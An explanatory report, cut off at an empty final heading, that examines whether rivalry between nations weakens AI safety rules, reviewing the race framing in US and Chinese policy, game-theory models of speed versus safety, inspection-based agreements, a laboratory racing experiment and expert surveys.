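# Does an AI race between nations weaken safety rules, and have international AI agreements held?

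## The claim that an AI race weakens safety rules, and how to test it

Over the past decade, governments have begun to write safety rules for artificial intelligence. Some rules require developers to test a model before releasing it, while others require accident reports or limit what a system may do. Over the same period, many politicians and technology executives have begun to describe AI development as a race between countries, usually the United States and China, that one of them will win. This AI race framing is often used to argue against regulation, on the grounds that rules slow down the country that adopts them and let its rival take the lead. Critics reply that if every government reasons this way, they will all end up with weak rules for a technology that could do great harm. Some critics hope that international agreements can prevent this.

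### From rivalry to weaker rules

The critics' claim has four steps. A government believes that it is in a race. It also believes that safety rules slow its own developers. It therefore repeals, weakens or declines to adopt such rules. Its rival notices and does the same.

The chain starts from a belief that there is a race, so it can operate even if no race exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. But any step in the chain can fail. For example, a government can worry about a rival and still think that rules help. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden took the threat from foreign monopolies seriously and concluded that America needed more competition at home, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.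 China was also getting tougher on its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, while American lobbyists were warning that antitrust law would favour Chinese firms.

People use "race to the bottom" for several different outcomes. In the strict sense, two or more governments weaken their rules in response to each other until all have weaker rules than they would prefer. Regulatory chill requires only one government, which delays a rule or never adopts it for fear of falling behind other countries. Chill is hard to detect because there is no record of a bill that nobody introduced.

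A government may also repeal, weaken or block binding rules for domestic reasons, such as ideology or corporate lobbying, and still cite a foreign rival because that argument is persuasive. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", but it also called for federal safety frameworks to drop their references to climate change, misinformation and diversity, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. It is hard to see how dropping those references would help the United States compete with China.

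Companies also race each other. OpenAI, Google and Meta would feel some pressure to skimp on testing even if China had no AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that the only real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches the most capable people at most mental tasks) is between companies, most of them American. The remedy depends on whether companies or states are racing. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares the problem with high-speed trading, where financial regulators responded to sudden crashes with "circuit breakers" that halt the market. One government can do the same to companies on its own territory, but states have no regulator above them and must arrange any restraint among themselves.

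Countries can agree on AI safety through a declaration, which states shared intent but creates no legal obligation, or through a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, is not legally binding. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds only one firm commitment in it, to meet again. Abiri blames the framing of AI as a race, in which each great power fears that binding limits would hold it back more than its rival.

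### How the framing spread

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. That September the press widely reported Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. American companies soon used the rivalry to their advantage. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as a reply to calls to split up Facebook. By the end of 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang had told a debate audience that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

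By then Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in 2021, described an "AI-accelerated competition". When the commission closed that October, its leaders continued their work in a privately funded body, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute treats this as a sign that an occasional talking point had become an institution. The argument was first used against antitrust and privacy law. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt America in its technology contest with China. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

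The investor Marc Andreessen later wrote, in an essay against AI safety rules, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But in January 2025, Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet changed military and industrial policy much, and that most of Washington had the milder goal of a general technological advantage over China.

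The tone has hardened since. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI as one of his first acts in office. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as a sign of where the debate stands. A later study from the AI Now Institute describes an "AI arms race 2.0", in which the rivalry is also used to justify subsidies, public investment and export controls on chips. Export controls are rules too, and some American chip companies strongly dislike them, so fear of a rival can add regulation as well as remove it.

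How far China sees AI as a race is disputed. Abiri says that Party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, and quotes Xi Jinping in 2018 on taking "the high ground" in core AI technologies. But "national survival" is Abiri's interpretation, and the quotations mostly express a wish for leadership and self-reliance. In April 2025 Xi also told the Politburo to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

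### The case for racing

The first argument for racing is about security. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski held that peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the strong side has no need to fight and the weak side would be foolish to try. On this view, a large American lead in AI would deter attack. The second argument is about values. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

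A second argument is that a lead over rivals gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. For example, a country a year ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still arrive first, which a country level with its rival could not do. Some researchers add that they can only learn to control advanced systems by working on them, so slowing the development of these systems also slows safety research.

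The case for racing depends heavily on what China would do if America held back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post that criticizes that case, observes that advocates usually say China would race regardless. Restraint gains little if they are right, but if they are wrong, American racing could prompt China to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Aschenbrenner's argument supports deregulation less than people who borrow it tend to assume. A lead makes people safer only if the leader eventually uses the extra time for safety work, and safety rules are an obvious way to make companies do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US administration would use a lead this way. They write that it has announced that it wants global dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. They also ask how the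 United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and what would stop a would-be dictator at home from using it.

### Is there a race at all?

Scharre says there is no arms race in the technical sense. He uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Those figures are now old, and a bigger budget could overturn his conclusion. His alternative description, a security dilemma, has lasted better. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and they respond.

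Scharre accepts that militaries, despite strong reasons to want reliable equipment, may skip tests if they believe a rival is about to field an AI system first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the haste on a funding deadline, so the example shows the danger of rushing without showing that foreign rivals cause it.

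In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the idea of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that neither country has imposed secrecy on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China under conditions, which would be odd if it were racing China. This doesn't prove that the threat is imaginary, since people with a financial interest in a claim can be right. But it weakens the last step of the argument, because a race to the bottom requires both countries to be racing. Both works accept that China might start racing if it comes to believe the American account.

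Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that "race" is the wrong metaphor for military AI because there is no finish line and rivals soon catch up with any leader. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also think an AI lead might last if systems could improve themselves, so that a small advantage compounds, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Most of their disagreement with people who favor racing is about that forecast.

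### Would cutting rules pay?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether a country that wanted to win an AI race should cut its safety rules, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He sets aside whether the race is real and argues that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions all hold.

The first is that extra speed produces a durable lead. Against this, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times China's computing capacity and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. This is the best evidence in the article, but it shows how close the follower came on particular tests, and is little help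 in judging what a leader could do with its months ahead. Abiri concedes that if a single year of superiority were decisive, the sacrifice might be rational.

The second assumption is that rules slow AI development enough for removing them to matter. Abiri's counter-evidence comes mostly from outside AI. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases compare well-run regulation with slower regulation, but a government considering repeal needs to compare rules with no rules. He also presents a survey of investors about digital assets as early data on AI regulation. The research he cites on environmental rules supports his argument better. One of his AI examples counts against him. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's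 chatbot for roughly six months. This shows that China has AI rules, but it is a long delay in a field where, by his account, leads last for months.

The third assumption is a net gain in security, which Abiri disputes mainly by argument. He reasons that labels on synthetic media, tests for help with biological weapons and checks on systems that might escape control will not be widely adopted unless the law requires them, so deregulation helps propagandists and terrorists first. He cites real incidents, including a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved stock markets in 2023, but does not show that a particular rule would have prevented them. For the longer term, he relies on expert warnings and a fictional scenario. He also refers to a leak of Meta's Llama 3 model and an "Orca-2025 incident", but the sources in his footnote concern earlier Llama models and support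 neither.

If Abiri is right on all three counts, governments are unwise to cut rules for the sake of the race, but it is still unclear whether the race is why they cut them. His evidence on motives is quotations, and there are plenty. Senator Ted Cruz wants to "outrace" China and not burden developers with "European-style regulations"; OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security. But this argument, though common, does not always win. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters promoted as a way to beat China, passed the House of Representatives in 2025 but never became law.

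### Four predictions

If rivalry between states does weaken safety rules, the policy record should show four things.

1. **Officials cite the rival when they cut rules.** This is the easiest prediction to satisfy, since talk is cheap and a government with domestic motives would say the same. Silence about the rival would count heavily against the claim.

2. **Cuts follow a rival's gains or a rival's cuts.** The order of events matters. On 27 January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's new model showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. Trump had already rescinded it. A rival's success that turns up afterwards, as a justification, cannot have caused the decision.

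3. **Governments cut rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, more than other rules.** Those are the models the race is supposedly about. A government that loosens rules on banks, power plants and chatbots all at once probably just dislikes regulation.

4. **The countries most engaged in the race cut most.** The United States and China should then loosen their rules more than countries with no prospect of leading. If countries far from the frontier deregulate just as eagerly, the cause is more likely to be lobbying, a slow economy or the wish to attract investment.

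## What game theory predicts about speed and safety

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to work out when rivalry leads to a race to the bottom. They start with assumptions about what the players want and know, then find the stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. This method can show what follows from the assumptions, but not that governments behave that way. Some of the best-known models are about companies, or about "teams" that could be companies or governments.

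The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each decide whether to cut safety to go faster. Each does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust game, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too, and cuts safety only because it fears that the other will. Both games can end in a race, so they may be hard to tell apart, but the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, countries have little reason to keep a promise unless someone can punish cheating. In a trust game, each side only needs to see that the other is being careful. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust game.

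### Lead and enmity

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

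A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which the follower values at s(1 − e). So overtaking pays when

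s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind, so the leader would lose the race. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from a rival's success and will accept almost any risk to prevent it. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80% with the same technology.

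This gives some support to people who want a bigger American lead, since the leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety. But it does so because the model assumes that the leader gains nothing extra from winning by a wide margin. Rendall and colleagues question this assumption when they doubt that the present US administration would use a lead for safety. In the formula, halving enmity also improves safety as much as doubling the lead does, an alternative that advocates of racing rarely mention.

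### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk for any number of teams, and for teams that know less about each other. The table applies their formulas to a case with enmity 1 and µ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
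| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk here because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best team and the second best is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, extra teams raise the risk by lowering each team's chance of winning. Each of five teams expects to win only one time in five, so planning to be careless if it wins lowers its expected payoff only a little.

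Knowing how far apart they are raises the risk because two teams can then tell when the race is close. Teams that don't know must choose one safety level for every possible gap between them, and most gaps are too large for a small cut in safety to change who wins. Teams that know they are almost level know that a small cut would decide the race, so they have more reason to make one.

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know, but its formulas give some exceptions. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, two teams face a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when both capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four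 others than against one.

In a later model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*) find that public information is usually less risky than private information. States that discover they are nearly level may cut safety drastically, but states that discover they are far apart may compete less. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the eventual loser affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because of moral hazard, the temptation to be careless when others share the consequences.

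### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, defeat and disaster are equally bad at full enmity. But a government that thinks an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would presumably rather lose to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this preference in a model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

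A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, and if a pausing state wins there is none. When both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is uncertainty about the technology. With no lead, P is one half. As the lead grows, P approaches 1, and it does so faster when σ is small. A state that races while the other pauses in effect adds 0.15 to its position. When σ is 0.2, this turns an even chance of winning into 68%.

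Take two evenly matched states with σ = 0.2 and W = 1, so that a safe defeat is worth nothing. The paper's formulas give each state these expected payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

When C is 0.5, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1.5, the states are in a trust game, where each does better by matching its rival's choice to pause or race. When C is 3, each does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so both want a moratorium. The game changes at C values of about 0.76 and 2.16.

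These thresholds depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues also consider, a state that pauses alone has only an 18% chance of winning, compared with 32% before. C must then reach about 8.9 for a state to pause alone.

When one state has a lead, the two states can choose differently. With a lead of 0.2, σ back at 0.2 and C = 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because even if the laggard races, the leader still has a 56% chance of winning. The laggard takes the opportunity to race, so there is no moratorium even though the leader's restraint is rational.

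When both states agree to a moratorium in this model, one of them still wins the race, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model therefore compares careful development with careless development, and leaves out the possibility that a real pause could end with the safety problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: each state chooses only once, acts as a single decision-maker and knows how bad a disaster would really be.

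They argue that governments increasingly see that cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's choice of examples, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

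### When the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan models two states that are close to deploying AGI, where the winner takes most or all of the prize, and finds that the prospect of a larger disaster doesn't deter either of them.

Suppose that deploying an AGI uses up 10 units of value and that the AGI has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the state that deployed it first gains a prize worth V; otherwise, a disaster causes each state a loss of 100. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5V − 50 − 10, while a state that lets its rival deploy can expect −50. The expected loss from disaster is 50 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than 20.

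Judged on its own, though, deployment is worthwhile only when V is more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 60, a state expects to lose 30 by deploying, but it deploys because it would lose 50 if its rival deployed first. If the disaster is ten times worse, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy if this state does not. If both held back, they would lose nothing, which is better than losing 30. So with the same payoffs, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do best to hold back too, which makes this a trust game. Tan draws a similar contrast with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. That model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. The models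 share most of their mathematics but differ on whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop.

In another version of the model, a larger disaster makes the race worse. Suppose each state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Winning is then worth more to each state, by the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference it sees in safety. If a state thinks it has a 60% chance of building AGI safely and its rival has a 40% chance, a disaster with a harm of 100 adds 20 to the value of winning. The state most worried about disaster could therefore rush the most.

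Tan suggests making the deploying state put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the deploying state would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. But the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to make each state as cautious as their joint interest requires, and Tan admits that nobody could afford that. Nobody could collect it from a sovereign state either. The alternative is to share the prize. If the loser received half, neither state would gain by rushing, and in the example above about 45% would be enough.

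### Companies that can watch each other

The players in these models choose once, or face one final decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the best AI stays within what safety researchers understand. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time. Pacing means developing AI at speed g, in step with safety. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Three results follow, depending on the danger of racing (the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which a race leads to disaster):

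- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't keep up permanent pacing, but racing is stable.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is below 0.5, each company earns more on average if both race than if both pace, even allowing for the disaster. This calculation leaves out the public's losses, so the public might prefer that both pace. Between 0.5 and 1, the companies are trapped because both would earn more if both paced, but a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses money. Above 1, a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

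These results apply when companies' AI starts out level with safety knowledge. If AI is already far ahead, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up.

Information has a different effect here than in the 2013 model, where a team learns how close its rival is but has no later chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. If companies can hide new AI systems for a while before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators see unreleased systems.

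Complete openness would slow the race even more, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The paper models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If each published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real companies keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

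Without such openness, the three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common speed rule would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But the 18 months and the 75% are inputs, taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The more useful result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

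### Agreements between countries

In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep up a pause in AI development. The payoffs put them in a prisoner's dilemma. For each country, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6.

Inspections can deter a country from cheating on an agreement. If inspectors catch the violation in time, the rival resumes development and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, so inspectors don't need to catch every violation. But at that rate, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Racing also remains stable, so the countries may never reach an agreement even if a workable one exists.

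"In time" means before the cheater catches up. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to learn as the gap closes. This gives a leader some room to slow down even without an agreement. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years a follower that broke the agreement could catch up in 5.7 months.

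As this window shrinks, the agreement needs more inspection, and neither country will pay more for inspection than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan says no evidence guides the model's values for national survival and strategic control, so these figures are illustrations. The more general lesson is that the window shrinks wherever countries pause research but keep building data centres.

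The benefit of a pause depends even more on the assumptions. After a two-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if all danger ends when the first country completes its AI, but 79% if the second country's programme remains dangerous until it is complete too.

A lagging country could also agree to give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact, which can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

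### Weak rules and safer technology can backfire

In the models of states above, a government chooses its level of safety directly, but real governments write rules for companies, and companies adjust to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and shares revenue with a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two are partners, so the model does not describe a race.

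A simple version shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without rules, each adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company earns a profit of 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.8. The builder can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway. The builder's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

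If the regulator instead requires the builder to reach 1.2 and the finished product to reach 2.4, safety rises and each company earns 3.36. Each had been spending too little because half the benefit went to its partner, and the rule commits both to spending more. This result assumes that customers pay for safety, which may not be true of protection against rare disasters. Under that assumption, a safety rule can benefit the companies that must follow it. A country could also add a rule and end up with less safety, so a new rule in the policy record is not proof that safety improved.

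Making a technology safer can similarly fail to reduce the overall risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states have been avoiding the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer may tempt the states to deploy them. The extra use can cancel out the safety improvement or even raise the overall risk.

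Their model also complicates the case for a larger lead, which always made the winner safer in the 2013 model. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is not far behind will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, and the shared risk then falls if it draws level. A wider lead can therefore add risk if it leaves a hostile rival close enough to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later looked for this reaction in human players.

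## What experiments and surveys show

Game theory shows what rivals would do if they reasoned in a certain way. To test whether people behave that way, researchers have run role-play games and paid volunteers to race each other. Pollsters have also asked voters whether they want their government to race.

### A race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company competing with one anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so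 nobody knew when the race would end.

Players earned points worth two pence each. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each for the round, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest won a much larger prize of 100 points, which players shared if they tied. Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race, and the risk was higher the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

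The payoffs make more sense if each player sticks to one choice throughout. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, the expected points are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 60% and 90% versions, this is a trust game, since each player does best by matching the other. In the 10% version, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the race doesn't harm them. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win a nine-round race, and it carried only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version. This may be why players chose Unsafe so often in every version, 64% of the time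 in the 10% version and 56% in each of the others.

The results supported neither prediction the researchers had made before collecting data: that players would be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that people with a taste for gambling would behave differently from the rest. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which was added later, but the versions ran one after another with different recruits. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

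The rival's last move better predicted what players did. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This is the closest the experiment comes to a race to the bottom, but Fernández Domingos and Han found it only while exploring the data after their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more aggressive than others, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

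The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even that result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players chose in the first round. According to the published coefficients, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. These results give little support to the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a hostile laggard takes risks with safety.

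The players' situation was very different from that of governments. They were individuals with a bonus of at most £5 at stake, and they could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or send inspectors. Reckless winners hurt only themselves, whereas people fear an AI disaster that would also hurt the losers and everyone else. Most importantly, no version of the game had people develop the technology without a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. It weakly suggests that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is the last step in the critics' argument. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded Han's part of the work.

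### Role-play and expert opinion

Role-play exercises include some of the politics that laboratory games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races destabilised the games, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

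But the results of these games partly depend on how they are designed. Players who are told that they are in a contest, and whose rivals advance every turn, will probably compete. The evidence also comes from the recollections of the people who ran the games, so it may partly reflect what they expected to see. The games can show how an agreement might come about or break down, but not how likely either is.

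Experts on these questions also consider racing dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how severe 24 risks would be over the following five years. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5. It was at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

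The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If governments and companies took "pragmatic" precautions, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk.

These figures are weak evidence on whether national rivalry weakens rules. The definition covers companies as well as states, and it assumes that racing makes AI less safe, so the experts were judging how bad the effect would be, not whether it exists. The fall to 7% also assumes that governments and companies take the precautions a race is supposed to discourage. Competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that experts most often named in their top three concerns. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia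 paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no say over the results.

### Does talk of a race move the public?

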